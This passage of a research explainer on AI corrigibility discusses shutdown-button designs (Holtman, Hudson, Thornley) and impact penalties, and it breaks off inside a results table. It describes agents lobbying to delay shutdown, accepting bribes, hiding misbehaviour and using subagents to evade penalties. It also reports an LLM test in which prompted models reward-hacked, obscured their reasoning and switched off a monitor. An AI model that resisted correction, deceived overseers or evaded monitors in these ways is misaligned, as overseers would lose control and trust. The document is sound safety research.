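Holtman also ran the agent with 90% of the correction, to make it care a little about what happens after the stop button is pressed and so choose a second assembly line that can be stopped. The agent chose that line, but it also lobbied twice to delay the button press, with a lobbying power of 0.6.

With two petrol lines, the agent earns 40 units per step before the press and 10 afterwards, once the second line has stopped. Each step of delay would normally gain it 30, but the correction cancels only nine tenths of that, leaving a gain of 3. The first two lobbying actions each delay the press by a whole step and carry a penalty of 2, so both are worthwhile.

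With only one line, the agent would still gain 1 unit per step of delay, so the penalty needed to deter lobbying would be about 1 unit, instead of 10, times the agent's lobbying power. A penalty of one car (2 units) would be enough at a power of 1, but not at a power of 5, where the agent would gain 5 units. If the correction were 99% accurate, the penalty needed at a power of 5 would be half a unit, or a quarter of a car.

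Effort penalties and indifference can therefore complement each other. A good indifference correction leaves the agent only a small incentive to manipulate people, which a moderate penalty can outweigh. The penalty must still grow with the agent's power to influence people.

### The harm done by very large penalties

If designers do not know how large the penalty must be, they might choose one so high that it is almost certainly enough. Holtman's simulations of bribery test something similar, though they penalise changes to the reward function rather than effort.

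Just before step 3, a creature called the Bribal Cat offers the agent new petrol cars if it deletes its correction function. The agent refuses 4 cars but accepts 6, and its successor, which no longer has the correction, then lobbies to delay the press. A bribe of 4 cars is not enough because the agent foresees this lobbying and counts the cars its successor will lose by it.

In some runs, the agent responds to the offer before receiving it. At a lobbying power of 1.5, an agent that expects a bribe of 6 cars lobbies during the first two steps for an earlier press. It still has the correction during those steps, and uses it to judge what position to leave its successor in.

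Holtman then subtracted 10,000 units whenever the reward function changed. The agent now refused 5,004 cars and accepted 5,006, as one would expect, since 5,000 cars at 2 units each are worth exactly the penalty. With a large penalty, corrupting the agent takes a larger offer, but someone who can offer enough will still succeed.

The penalty can also distort the agent's other behaviour. Holtman warns that if it is too high, the agent will spend a lot of resources protecting its reward function from very unlikely dangers, such as giant meteorites. With a penalty of 10,000, the agent would give up a car to reduce the chance of such a loss by just over 0.02 percentage points. An agent with many such opportunities might build very few cars.

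The agent would also be easy to threaten. An attacker could demand two cars and promise to alter the reward function if the agent refused. The cars are worth 4 units, so handing them over is worthwhile if the agent thinks the chance of the attack is above 0.04% and that doing so will prevent it. Raising the penalty to a million would lower this threshold to 0.0004%. The threat could work even if the attacker were unable to carry it out, as long as the agent was unsure of that.

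A very large penalty on effort could expose an agent to threats in the same way. If the penalty is 10,000 per unit of effort, anyone who can make the agent work harder can threaten to do so.

Some attacks succeed whatever the penalty. Holtman imagines an Unstoppable Weasel that chews through the agent's wiring and scrambles its reward function. If no action can keep the weasel out, no reward function can make the agent corrigible, so any proof of corrigibility has to assume something about the agent's world.

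### Employees who lobby their employers

Economists have studied a similar problem in companies. *Employment Contracts, Influence Activities, and Efficient Organization Design* (Milgrom, 1988) begins with workers who would lose a lot by changing jobs. An efficient contract usually does not compensate them for everything that happens after they are hired. If managers can make decisions that affect these workers, the workers will waste time trying to influence those decisions.

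Paul Milgrom and John Roberts develop this idea in a chapter of *Perspectives on Positive Political Economy* (Alt and Shepsle 1990). They call the resulting losses influence costs, which include the time employees spend trying to influence decisions, the bad decisions that result, and the losses from the organisation's attempts to prevent both. For example, candidates for promotion may polish their credentials when they should be doing their present jobs.

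The lost time may not deter anyone, because the employer bears much of the loss. Similarly, the car factory's owners lose a car whenever the agent lobbies, but this deters the agent only to the extent that its reward function counts the loss.

Milgrom and Roberts consider whether managers could simply ignore attempts at influence, or punish them severely. They assume that organisations do so whenever they can, but managers often depend on the affected employees for information and will want to use it once they have it. For instance, a manager may promise to promote the most productive worker but later prefer the best qualified one. Employees who foresee this will work on their qualifications. Operators who depend on an AI for advice about its own replacement would face the same temptation to listen.

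One remedy in the chapter is close to utility indifference. Companies can use pay and promotion policies to make employees "more nearly indifferent" to decisions, which gives them less reason to resist change or lobby. Milgrom and Roberts point to Japanese firms with lifetime employment for key decision makers, small differences in pay between people of similar age, and promotion mostly by seniority. These firms can involve employees in decisions without encouraging too much lobbying.

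Such policies have drawbacks too. Companies may put less qualified people in important jobs, and good employees may leave because they can earn more elsewhere. Companies can also restrict communication between employees and decision makers, but then they lose useful information.

Milgrom's 1988 paper recommends limiting managers' discretion, especially over decisions that matter a lot to employees but little to the organisation. Powell (2013), in *An Influence-Cost Model of Organizational Practices and Firm Boundaries*, similarly finds that rigid practices can be the best response to influence, even if they otherwise look inefficient. This remedy works less well for correcting an AI, because its operators do not know in advance when its goal will turn out to be wrong and so need the discretion to change it.

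An employer can make its staff only roughly indifferent because it does not know exactly how much each decision matters to each person. Holtman's correction can be exact because the simulated agent has a known reward function and a perfect model of the factory. Holtman argues that the proofs also hold for agents that are still learning about the world, if their predictions are consistent enough. But designers who do not know an agent's goals are in much the same position as the employer. The run with 90% of the correction is then a better guide than the run with the full correction, and the size of the effort penalty for influencing people matters again.

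## Designs in which a small cost is enough

Holtman's corrected factory agent had nothing to gain by interfering with its button, so a loss of just 1% of one step's production was enough to deter it. Rubi Hudson of the University of Toronto and Elliott Thornley have each proposed a more general way to remove the gain, so that almost any penalty would deter an agent from influencing its own correction. Hudson lets the agent refuse corrections without penalty, but rewards it for not refusing. Thornley would train agents to have no preference about when people shut them down.

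### A free way to refuse

*Corrigibility Transformation* starts with an agent that can either take its best action or first accept a penalty to unplug its off switch. With either action, it also decides whether to obey a request to stop. *Defining corrigible and useful goals*, Hudson's informal account of the design, compares this to replacing a "Shutdown" button with a "Please Shut Down" button.

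Suppose that the agent gets a reward of 100 for finishing the job and a penalty of 10 for unplugging the switch, and that people are about to ask it to stop. The last column shows the agent's rewards after Hudson's transformation, with a bonus of 1 for accepting requests.

| Option | Value under the original goal | Reward after the transformation |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the switch alone and refuse requests | 100 | 100 |
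| Unplug the switch and refuse requests | 90 | 90 |
| Unplug the switch and accept requests | 90 | 91 |
| Leave the switch alone and accept requests | 0 | 101 |

The original agent refuses the request. Refusing carries no penalty, so the agent has no reason to incur one by unplugging the switch. If the transformed agent accepts, it gets what it would have got for refusing, plus the bonus, so it leaves the switch alone and stops.

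In general, the reward for taking action *a* in situation *s* is

*R*(*s*, *a*) = *Q*(*s*, *a*, refuse) + *δ* if the agent accepts updates, and *Q*(*s*, *a*, refuse) if it refuses them.

Here *Q* is a forecast of the total reward, under the original goal, if the agent takes the action, refuses any update and keeps pursuing that goal. The bonus *δ* can be any positive amount. The agent maximises only the reward for its present action, so it has no reason to protect its goal for the sake of later rewards. It still makes long-term investments, because the forecast includes their results.

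The bonus gives the agent no reason to provoke a request, because the agent receives the bonus for being willing to accept a request, whether or not one arrives. The design also avoids a fault that Soares and colleagues found in utility indifference, where an agent builds an arm to press its button after bad news. Hudson's forecast assumes that the agent will refuse the press, so building the arm only wastes resources. The agent also can't gain by corrupting its own forecasts, since designers can give the reward after the agent chooses an action but before it carries it out.

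The forecasts can be accurate only if the agent is actually able to refuse. Hudson says training has to let some refusals stand, but conjectures that their frequency could fall to zero over time. This ability to refuse is a risk, because an agent that learned the original goal instead of the transformed one could use it to resist correction. A commenter on the informal account objected that learning the forecasts means running the uncorrectable agent for many steps, which seems feasible only in a simulation. Hudson replied that starting from a pretrained model would shorten the process, and that the difficulty applies to training any very advanced AI.

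### What the theorem guarantees

Hudson's main theorem covers every "basic" goal, meaning one that places no intrinsic value on which goal the agent has. According to the theorem, the transformed goal is corrigible in the sense that the agent's best actions would stay the same if update requests were certain to have no effect. The agent therefore never acts in order to prevent or cause an update. This applies only to requests made through channels the designers have approved, so the agent may still resist a thief who tries to reprogram it.

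The theorem also shows that, until someone sends an update, the agent does as well by its original goal as an untransformed agent would. Much like Holtman's proof, this part assumes that the agent's goal affects the world only through its actions. Hudson expects any violation of this assumption to favour the corrigible agent, because people will probably cooperate with it more readily. The ICML 2026 version of *Corrigibility Transformation* adds proofs that no other corrigible goal performs better and that the agent has a reason to let people override an action partway through.

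The main limitation, given in a footnote to the paper, is that the reward does not strictly discourage the agent from preventing updates when doing so carries no penalty. Designers therefore have to make sure that disrupting the update channels carries one. If unplugging the switch in the example carried no penalty, it would tie with leaving the switch alone at 101.

A very small cost may also be too little when the agent has to learn its forecasts. Hudson points out that forecasting errors do not affect the choice between accepting and refusing, because both rewards use the same forecast. But the agent makes separate forecasts for leaving the switch alone and for unplugging it. If unplugging costs 2 and the forecasts can be wrong by 5, the agent may unplug the switch by mistake. The cost of interference therefore has to exceed the likely error, which could be large in a complicated job.

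An agent may also want an update, for example one that would make it more capable. For such cases, Hudson bases the reward on the higher of two forecasts, one for accepting the update and one for refusing it. This restores the agent's reason to lobby. If an update would raise the forecast from 100 to 150, the agent can gain up to 50 by persuading its operators to send it, and a small effort penalty will not deter the agent.

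Hudson extends the design to subagents by letting an agent refuse updates on behalf of every agent it creates, and rewarding it as if it had refused them all. This removes the advantage of building subagents that nobody can correct, but such subagents may still be easier to build, so Hudson adds a penalty for building them. The penalty needs a definition of creating an agent, which Armstrong thought almost impossible to write. Hudson also doubts that anyone will find a complete definition, but hopes that a trained agent could learn the category from examples. The other major limitation given in the informal account is that the design assumes the agent follows causal decision theory, meaning it considers only what its present choice will cause.

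### Tests in two gridworlds

Hudson trained small neural networks in gridworlds, simple simulated worlds made of square tiles. In one, the agent had to cross two tiles to reach its goal, and each tile had a 90% chance of shutting it down. One tile stood for an approved shutdown channel and the other for an unapproved one. The agent could take a detour to press a button that disabled either tile, and most versions could also refuse an approved shutdown without penalty. Hudson wanted the agent to disable only the unapproved tile.

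The table shows how 64 training runs of each version turned out when both tiles were active at the start.

| Version | Disabled the approved channel | Refused an approved shutdown | Accepted an approved shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, can refuse | 10.9% | 78.1% | 6.3% |
| Small reward for accepting | 10.9% | 78.1% | 6.3% |
| Large reward for accepting | 10.9% | 75.0% | 9.4% |
| Cannot refuse | 62.5% | 0% | 0% |
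| Corrigibility transformation | 3.1% | 0% | 89.1% |

The results support both steps of the design. Agents that could not refuse often took the detour to disable the approved channel, while ordinary agents that could refuse without penalty seldom did. After the transformation, agents accepted instead of refusing, at close to the 90% rate at which the tile sent its signal. When both tiles were already disabled, the transformed agents reached the goal in every run.

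The comparison with the large reward is weaker evidence. The agent received 128 for accepting shutdown and 32 for reaching the goal, so its best plan was to accept. If the tile failed to send a signal, the agent should have stepped back onto it to try again. The networks did not learn this, so their behaviour shows what they picked up in a short training run. A better-trained agent with the same reward might try hard to get itself shut down.

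In the other gridworld, an agent earned a reward of 1 for each piece of fruit, ripe or unripe. If it picked unripe fruit that someone was supervising, it had a 90% chance of receiving an update that would make it pick only ripe fruit. When fruit covered 60% of the tiles, the transformed agents accepted 97.7% of updates, and agents with a large reward for accepting accepted 96.4%. When fruit covered 20%, these rates fell to 95.0% and 74.4%. Ordinary agents refused about 95% of the time.

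In this world, agents that could not refuse updates learned to avoid the supervisor. When the most fruit was available, they picked an average of 0.33 supervised pieces and 5.15 unsupervised unripe ones. They had no button to disable, but they could prevent correction by misbehaving while unsupervised.

### A test on language models

The 2026 version of *Corrigibility Transformation* also includes a test on three language models. Hudson gave each model 64 problems from ImpossibleBench, programming tasks in which any program that meets the specification fails the tests. In the prompt, Hudson told the models to cheat, a behaviour known as reward hacking. Hudson also warned them that a monitor would read their reasoning and that their code would not run if the monitor detected an intention to cheat, but added that obscuring their reasoning could help them avoid detection.

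In one version of the prompt, the models' goal was to pass the tests without getting caught, and they could switch off the monitor with a short command. In the transformed version, they had the same command, and Hudson told them to think and write as if they would use it, but not to use it.

| Model | Switched off the monitor: ordinary prompt | Switched off the monitor: transformed prompt | Obscured its reasoning: ordinary prompt | Obscured its reasoning: transformed prompt |
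|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2.5 | 87.5% | 3.1% | 46.6% | 0.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 32.8% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GLM-5-Turbo | 100% | 0% | 1.7% | 0% |
| All three | 73.4% | 1.0% | about 17% | 0.1% |

The models cheated in about 90% of runs under either prompt, and the monitor detected nearly all of the cheating. The design should produce this result, because it changes how an agent responds to oversight but not the rest of its goal.

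But a test by prompt alone can show only that models understand and follow such an instruction. The transformed prompt told them not to switch off the monitor, so it is not surprising that they stopped. Hudson did not try a prompt that simply forbade it, so we cannot tell whether the more elaborate wording made any difference. The fall in obscured reasoning is more interesting, because the prompt did not explicitly forbid it. However, the transformed prompt also left out the aim of not getting caught, which could explain the fall. Hudson did not train the models on transformed rewards, so the test gives no evidence about whether training would instil such a goal.

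Kimi-K2.5 obscured its reasoning 46.6% of the time when it could switch off the monitor and 42.3% of the time when it couldn't. This result counts against the theory, under which a model that can switch off the monitor without effort should have no reason to hide its reasoning as well.

*The Veto Variable* (2026) cites Soares and colleagues for the view that building an agent stably indifferent to correction is still an open design problem. It adds that Laurent Orseau and Armstrong's alternative, which adjusts how an agent learns from interruptions, works only for some learning algorithms and guarantees indifference only in the limit of learning.

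### Agents with no preference about when they are shut down

In Thornley's proposal, an agent has preferences over its possible "lives", each lasting from when it starts until people shut it down. Suppose the agent cares about paperclips. Between two lives of the same length, it prefers the one with more paperclips. Between lives of different lengths, it has no preference and chooses at random. This differs from valuing the two lives equally, because adding any number of paperclips to one of them does not make the agent prefer it.

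To train such an agent, designers would give it less reward for repeatedly choosing to run for the same length of time, and would keep it from remembering its earlier choices. Thornley and colleagues found that this worked well in simple reinforcement-learning agents. Thornley also argues that this pattern of choice is simpler to instil than an aversion to resisting shutdown, because whether an action counts as resistance depends on complex human preferences. For example, an agent can delay shutdown by manipulating its user or by satisfying them.

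In practice, an agent can rarely choose exactly how long it will live. It can usually only change the probabilities, as in this example of Thornley's.

| Choice | If shutdown comes at step 2 | If shutdown comes at step 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 1 paperclip (90% chance) | 3 paperclips (10% chance) | 1.2 |
| Resist shutdown | 0 paperclips (10% chance) | 2 paperclips (90% chance) | 1.8 |

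An ordinary agent resists shutdown because that gives it more paperclips on average. Thornley's agent compares the choices separately for each possible shutdown time. Resisting leaves it with one fewer paperclip whether shutdown comes at step 2 or step 3, so it allows the shutdown.

The argument relies on the principle that competent agents will not give anything up to shift probability between outcomes when they have no preference between them. Thornley imagines a customer at an ice-cream shop where spinning a wheel decides the flavour. A customer with no preference among the flavours would not bribe the seller to bias the spin. Likewise, an agent with no preference about when it is shut down will not resist shutdown if resisting means giving something up.

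Losing a thousandth of a paperclip would deter the agent as surely as losing a whole one. But the effort must leave the agent worse off for at least one possible lifespan and better off for none. Thornley thinks it does in almost all situations, because the agent could have spent the time, energy and computation on its goal.

This principle does not yet tell the agent whether to invest, since an investment pays off only if the agent lives long enough. With some further conditions, Thornley derives a rule that does. The agent maximises

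*V*(*A*) = Σ *w*ₙ*U*ₙ(*A*),

where *U*ₙ(*A*) is the expected utility of action *A* if shutdown comes at step *n*, and the weights *w*ₙ do not depend on the action. The agent behaves as if it could not affect its chance of being shut down at any step.

Thornley's agent can be reckless. Suppose an agent can add $1 to its user's account by working or $2 by stealing, and will add another $100 if nobody shuts it down early. The chance of an early shutdown is 1% if it works and 99% if it steals, so working earns $100 on average and stealing earns $3. Thornley's agent steals, because stealing earns $1 more than working whether or not it is shut down early. Thorstad argues that designs developed for the shutdown problem carry a high "safety tax", meaning a loss of performance, and this case is a clear example. Thornley replies that operators can shut the agent down and retrain it to value stolen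 money less.

### When unlikely survival counts too much

Hudson's related criticism is that, because the weights are fixed, what the agent expects after a very unlikely event can dominate its choice, which could harm its performance or make it incorrigible. The informal account describes a similar problem with forecasts that assume an agent has survived. If people press a button that reliably shuts the agent down, the few possibilities in which it keeps running may be very strange, and any estimate of their value will be unreliable. Hudson's own agent avoids this problem because it really can refuse, so refusal is an ordinary event to forecast.

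Thornley considers an agent that does resist for this kind of reason. The agent treats surviving after resisting as evidence that it is powerful, so it expects to make 10 paperclips if it resists and survives. With equal weights, resisting scores 0 + 10 and allowing shutdown scores 1 + 3, so the agent resists.

Thornley gives several replies, which also partly answer Hudson. Surviving after allowing shutdown is good news too, because it suggests that people will let the agent pursue its goal. The evidence also matters less as the agent becomes surer of its own abilities. Finally, an agent that resists for this reason will use as few resources as possible, since succeeding that way is even stronger evidence of power. Thornley expects such attempts almost always to fail. That is plausible for fighting off engineers, but much less plausible for persuasion if a single message can work as well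 as a long campaign.

Sometimes a small cost is not enough for Thornley's agent either. In one example, an agent has equal chances of getting good or bad news about its prospects. After bad news, it will run until the later shutdown date and earn $2. After good news, it has an 80% chance of being shut down early with $2 and a 20% chance of running until the later date and earning $5. Before the news arrives, the agent can build a robot that will resist shutdown on its behalf after good news, cutting the chance of early shutdown to 20%. Good news then accounts for more of the cases in which the agent reaches the later date, and its average earnings in those cases rise from $2.50 to $3.33. The agent therefore builds the robot if the robot is free.

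Thornley notes that a robot costing $1 would not be worth building. With equal weights, though, any price below about 42 cents is too low to deter the agent. An agent that deals with people may not need a robot, because it could get its operators to promise in advance to leave it running if its work goes well.

### Influence that is free or useful

Neither design deters persuasion that takes the agent no extra effort. Suppose an agent can write either a frank or a reassuring progress report. Both take the same effort and result in the same number of paperclips, but the reassuring one makes the operators less likely to intervene. Hudson's agent gets the same reward for either report. For any given length of life, Thornley's agent does equally well with either report, so it picks one at random. If the odds are even, it has about a 0.1% chance of writing ten frank reports in a row.

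If the reassuring report also helps with the task, for example by getting a budget approved sooner, both agents write it every time. If that help is worth an extra 3, Hudson's agent in the earlier example receives 104 instead of 101. It still meets the formal definition of corrigibility, because it would write the same report if no correction were possible. The definition rules out influencing people in order to avoid correction, but not influence that happens to have that effect. Holtman's agents could likewise lobby for other reasons.

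Thornley calls such resistance accidental and gives the example of an agent that builds a factory on top of its only shutdown button because that is the most convenient site. The proposed remedy is to have several independent ways of shutting the agent down, so that the agent is very unlikely to block them all by chance. This should work for buttons in different places, but it offers less protection against a misleading report, which can reach everyone who might press any of them.

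A small effort penalty would break some of these ties, but sometimes in the wrong direction. Suppose an agent notices a fault in its own goal, and reporting it would take effort. Hudson's agent gains nothing by reporting the fault, since the forecast assumes that it refuses whatever correction follows. Reporting would make shutdown come sooner for Thornley's agent, which will not spend effort to hasten or delay shutdown. Both agents therefore keep quiet unless their goals give them another reason to speak. Hudson accepts that the transformation does not make an agent keep people informed and suggests adding that requirement to the original goal. Designers would then have to specify what people need to know, which may be as hard as defining manipulation.

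## Penalising impact instead of effort

Unlike an effort penalty, an impact measure can distinguish a frank progress report from a reassuring one that takes the same effort, because the two reports have different results. The operators step in after the frank report and leave the agent alone after the reassuring one.

Researchers developed these measures for a broader problem than manipulation. Designers can tell a robot to carry a box across a room, but they can't list everything it should leave undamaged on the way. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, describe a general penalty for changing things. At each step the agent receives

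*r* − *β* × *d*(*s*; *s*′),

where *r* is the reward for its task, *s* is the state of the world after its action, *s*′ is the baseline state, *d* is a measure of how far one deviates from the other, and *β* is the weight of the penalty. In their examples, an agent should walk round a vase in its path but should break eggs to make an omelette. Suppose that breaking either counts as a deviation of 1 and the weight is 5. The agent will not break the vase for a shortcut worth 1, but it will break the eggs for an omelette worth 50.

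### Two measures of change

The deviation could simply be the difficulty of getting back to the baseline. But this reaches its maximum as soon as the agent does anything irreversible, so breaking a hundred vases is no worse than breaking one. Krakovna and colleagues therefore proposed relative reachability, which measures how many states the agent has put out of its own reach. Let *R*(*x*; *y*) be the reachability of state *y* from state *x*. It is 0 if the agent can never get from *x* to *y*, and otherwise it is at most 1 and may fall with the number of steps needed. Relative reachability is

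*d*(*s*; *s*′) = (1/*n*) Σ max(*R*(*s*′; *y*) − *R*(*s*; *y*), 0),

where the sum runs over all *n* possible states *y*. If a world has 1,000 states and an action permanently cuts the agent off from 100 that it could otherwise have reached, the action scores 0.1. New states that come within reach do not count.

Attainable utility preservation, or AUP, measures changes in the agent's ability to achieve goals. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, give the agent a set of auxiliary reward functions, which can be random and need have nothing to do with its task. *Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) is the total reward of type *i* that the agent could collect if it took action *a* and then did its best to pursue that reward alone. The agent maximises

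*R*(*s*, *a*) − *λ* × Σ|*Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) − *Q*ᵢ(*s*, ∅)| / *scale*,

where *R* is the reward for its task, ∅ means doing nothing, *λ* is the weight, and the scale can be the sum of the values *Q*ᵢ(*s*, ∅). Spilling paint in a factory interferes with many possible goals, probably including the one that the designers should have specified.

AUP penalises gains in ability as well as losses. An agent that hides in the factory to avoid shutdown can achieve more than one that is off, so a measure that counted only losses would not penalise hiding.

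### An agent that talks its overseer round

Suppose an agent can walk freely between four rooms and will get a reward of 1 for doing a job in one of them. Its overseer will soon switch it off permanently if the agent says nothing. One sentence would persuade the overseer to leave it running, and another would persuade the overseer to remove the off-switch. The agent can also turn itself off while the switch is there.

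This world has five states, one for each of the four rooms the agent could be in and one in which it is off. The baseline is what happens if the agent stays silent. Relative reachability counts a state as 1 if the agent can ever reach it. AUP uses four auxiliary goals here, each worth 1 if the agent reaches a particular room. The table shows the average change across these goals because the scale above would be zero for an agent about to be switched off.

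| What the agent does | Relative reachability | Relative reachability, counting gains too | AUP, average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Persuades the overseer to leave it running | 0 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Persuades the overseer to remove the switch | 0.2 | 1 | 1 |

Relative reachability in its usual form does not penalise the first manipulation, because the agent loses no options by staying on, so the agent will use that sentence whatever the weight. AUP gives the same sentence the largest possible score, so any weight above 1 outweighs the job that the agent would save.

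The same weight also deters nudges. A remark that raises the agent's chance of staying on from 50% to 51% adds 0.01 to the expected value of the job and counts as 0.01 of impact. Goldstein's effort threshold could not stop such a remark without also stopping the agent from accepting an offer.

*Towards a New Impact Measure* (Turner 2018), an earlier account of AUP, claims that these agents "take great care not to change the likelihood we shut them down". If reporting a fault would raise the chance of shutdown from 10% to 60%, the report has an impact of 0.5 and silence has none. So the agent has a reason not to report the fault, as well as a reason not to lie to avoid shutdown. More generally, a true warning and a false one have the same impact if they change the overseer's mind to the same extent.

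AUP can also miss persuasion when the agent has several chances to attempt it. Suppose the overseer will decide on Friday, and the agent could persuade them on Wednesday or Thursday. Compared with one day of silence, persuading on Wednesday hardly changes what the agent can achieve, because it could still speak on Thursday. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli work out a case in which the auxiliary reward is 1 for every step the agent is running. With their discount of 0.996 per step, running for ever is worth 250. If the agent has two steps in which to disable its switch, disabling it at once is worth 250 and waiting is worth 249. The penalty is therefore based on a difference of 1, although the agent would lose 250 if it were shut down. Comparing the action with doing nothing until after the moment of shutdown fixes this.

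### Choosing the baseline

The agent in this example was running at the start. If the baseline were the starting state, relative reachability would be 0 for staying on and 0.8 for being off, so the penalty would encourage the agent to persuade its overseer. A starting-state baseline counts every irreversible change, whoever causes it. Krakovna and colleagues illustrate this with a restaurant conveyor belt carrying sushi towards a hungry customer. Eating the sushi is irreversible, so the penalty gives the agent a reason to take the dish off the belt.

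An inaction baseline compares the world with how it would be if the agent had never acted. The customer would have eaten the sushi anyway, so the agent has no reason to interfere. A stepwise inaction baseline compares each action with doing nothing at that step only, so each change counts once. It needs a forecast of delayed effects, because a vase the agent puts on a conveyor belt may not break until several steps later.

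Doing nothing is not always a safe standard. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, point out that an agent driving on a motorway will probably crash if it does nothing. Krakovna and colleagues add that a driving agent would not be penalised for spilling coffee in the car, since the crash caused by doing nothing would have spilled it anyway. Designers can choose a better default, such as following the road, but finding one for each task takes expert knowledge. Lindner and colleagues consider this an unsolved problem for tasks that require continuous control.

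Impact is also hard to penalise because small actions can have large and unpredictable results. An agent that could forecast the weather in enough detail would find that moving across a room changes the weather. Similarly, saying "good morning" to a colleague alters the details of the colleague's whole day. A measure that counted all such details would make the agent do nothing. Lindner and colleagues discuss two remedies from earlier work by Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein. The agent could describe the world only in broad terms, or compare the probabilities of outcomes instead of two exact histories. The first may fail if a capable agent changes how it describes the world, and Lindner and colleagues knew of no working version of the second.

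### Undoing the agent's own work

Krakovna and colleagues use the example of an agent that is rewarded for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls and breaks to show a fault in the inaction baseline. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so every further step with an intact vase counts as a deviation and is penalised. Once the agent has the reward, it can stop the penalty by putting the vase back on the belt, which is called offsetting. Similarly, an agent that persuaded a patient to take a medicine might afterwards talk the patient out of it.

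The stepwise baseline removes this incentive, but it also removes the incentive for useful tidying up. Lindner and colleagues describe an agent that opens the front door to go shopping. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. Under the stepwise baseline, the agent incurs the penalty for the vase when it opens the door, and closing the door doesn't cancel the penalty, so the agent has no reason to close it.

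In later work, Krakovna and others suggested allowing all offsetting but rewarding the agent in every state where the task is complete. The agent would then leave the rescued vase alone. Lindner and colleagues object that such an agent keeps earning reward after it finishes, which gives it a new reason to prevent its own shutdown. They prefer to use a causal model to identify the effects of completing the task, such as the intact vase, and stop the agent from undoing only those. This works for tasks with a definite goal, but they leave open how to extend it to tasks that earn reward bit by bit.

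### Stopping other people from changing things

*Towards a New Impact Measure* begins with a dilemma about whether an agent's impact should include what other people do. Including their actions gives the agent a reason to stop them from doing things, while leaving them out gives it a reason to get people to cause harmful impacts on its behalf. Persuasion is the obvious way for an agent to do either.

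Turner's answer is to measure what the agent can achieve instead of what happens in the world. An AUP agent has no general reason to stop people from moving furniture or eating sushi. Turner also suggests that operators commit to shutting the agent down early only if they see it behave badly. Any misbehaviour they would notice then changes the chance of shutdown, and so counts as impact.

This gives the agent a reason to hide its misbehaviour as well as to avoid it. Turner expects the agent to do small bad things only when it is practically sure that nobody will find out, and lists concealment among the known ways to game the penalty. The proposed remedy, "intent verification", penalises any action that does not advance the agent's own goal more than doing nothing would. That could catch some tricks that look pointless, but a lie that keeps the agent running advances its goal and so passes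 the test.

### Setting the weight

If the weight is too low, the agent causes harm, and if it is too high, the agent does nothing. *Conservative Agency* suggests starting with a high weight and lowering it until the agent becomes useful. Lindner and colleagues reply that the range of good weights can be very small, and that designers who lower the weight in fixed steps may jump over it.

Suppose an honest job is worth 9 and has an impact of 2, while a manipulation is worth 8 and also has an impact of 2. The agent does the job at any penalty weight below 4.5 and manipulates people at any weight below 4. Designers who start at 10 and keep halving the weight will see the agent do nothing at 10 and 5, then do both at 2.5. If the manipulation were worth 10, no weight would allow the job and prevent the manipulation.

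*Towards a New Impact Measure* sets an impact budget based on a reference action, such as making one paperclip with a small machine. The agent's utility is always between 0 and 1, and the penalty for any action that exceeds the budget is greater than 1, so the agent never takes such an action. Designers would start with a tiny budget and raise it slowly. Turner concedes that nobody knows which new plans a larger budget will allow until they try it, and that greedy people could abuse the method.

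Even a perfectly weighted penalty would not separate good changes from bad ones. Lindner and colleagues imagine an AI that runs a chemical plant and is penalised for the mass of its waste. It may choose a process that releases a little toxic waste over one that releases a lot of oxygen. They note that designers can give more importance to some changes than others, but the designers then have to specify what they value, which a general penalty was supposed to make unnecessary.

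### Subagents that carry the impact

Turner argued in 2018 that creating a powerful successor has about as much impact as being one. Armstrong's *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* gives counterexamples in a simple world. A robot gets a reward when any robot presses a blue button. Its penalty depends on how much more easily it could press a red button than at the start, when it is eight squares away. If each turn of delay reduces a reward of 1 by a tenth, its initial ability to press the red button is worth 0.9⁸, or 0.43. A short route to the blue button passes beside the red one, where this ability rises to 0.9 and the impact is 0.47. If the penalty has a high weight, the robot takes a long detour.

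But the robot can also build a second robot and send that along the short route. The formula measures only how quickly the first robot could press the red button, and the first robot is still eight squares away. Armstrong points out that a boulder rolling down the corridor would work just as well as a second robot. Designers therefore can't easily fix the formula by including what the second robot could choose to do, because a boulder can't choose to turn south.

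The first robot has to give up some control for this to work. If the second robot obeyed when the first shouted "go south", the first could get the red button pressed quickly, and that ability would count towards the penalty. Similarly, the penalty covers an employee who follows the agent's orders but not one whom the agent has convinced to act independently. Successful manipulation often produces the second kind of employee.

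The stepwise baseline is even easier to evade, because doing nothing never incurs a penalty. The first robot can program its helper to wait two turns and then act without restriction. Switching the helper on does not change what the first robot could achieve, since the pause leaves the first robot time to reach the red button. From then on, the first robot does nothing and incurs no penalty, whatever the helper does. Forecasting several steps ahead does not solve the problem, because the helper can be programmed to watch the first robot and preserve its abilities only if the first robot behaves as the forecast assumes.

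Armstrong's extreme case is a helper that carries the agent around in a box and promises to obey it in circumstances that will never arise. The agent does not need a helper to reduce the penalty. If it can make itself unable to turn while walking, it can go straight past the red button without ever gaining the ability to press it. In both cases, the penalty depends on what the agent could do later, so the agent can reduce it by ruling out some of its own future actions.

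Some versions of the penalty are harder to evade. With an inaction baseline, the helper still cannot press the red button without affecting the score. A penalty on losing abilities also still works under that baseline. For instance, if the first robot gave its only pair of legs to an independent helper, it would lose the ability to reach the button. But a penalty that counts only losses is also the kind that let the agent persuade its overseer to leave it running.

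### Tests with an off-switch

Krakovna and colleagues tested these designs in gridworlds with simple learning agents. They trained each agent for 10,000 episodes, tried eight weights between 0.1 and 300, and averaged the results over 20 runs. Relative reachability and AUP both led the agent to push a box to a recoverable position instead of into a corner. In the sushi world, both made the agent interfere only when they used the starting-state baseline. The stepwise baseline prevented offsetting with every measure.

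In the off-switch world, the agent could disable the switch on its way to a goal. With the inaction baseline, the agent disabled the switch when relative reachability or AUP penalised only losses, but left it alone when they penalised any change.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli introduced this world and tested it with four others. The run ended before the agent could reach the goal unless it walked onto the switch within two steps, so an agent that accepted correction could not reach the goal. The AUP agents had 30 random auxiliary rewards and a weight of 0.67. The other four worlds tested whether an agent trapped a crate, bumped into a person, put a vase back after rescuing it or stopped a pallet on its way to a person.

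| Version | Off-switch | Other worlds passed |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | disabled | 2 of 4 |
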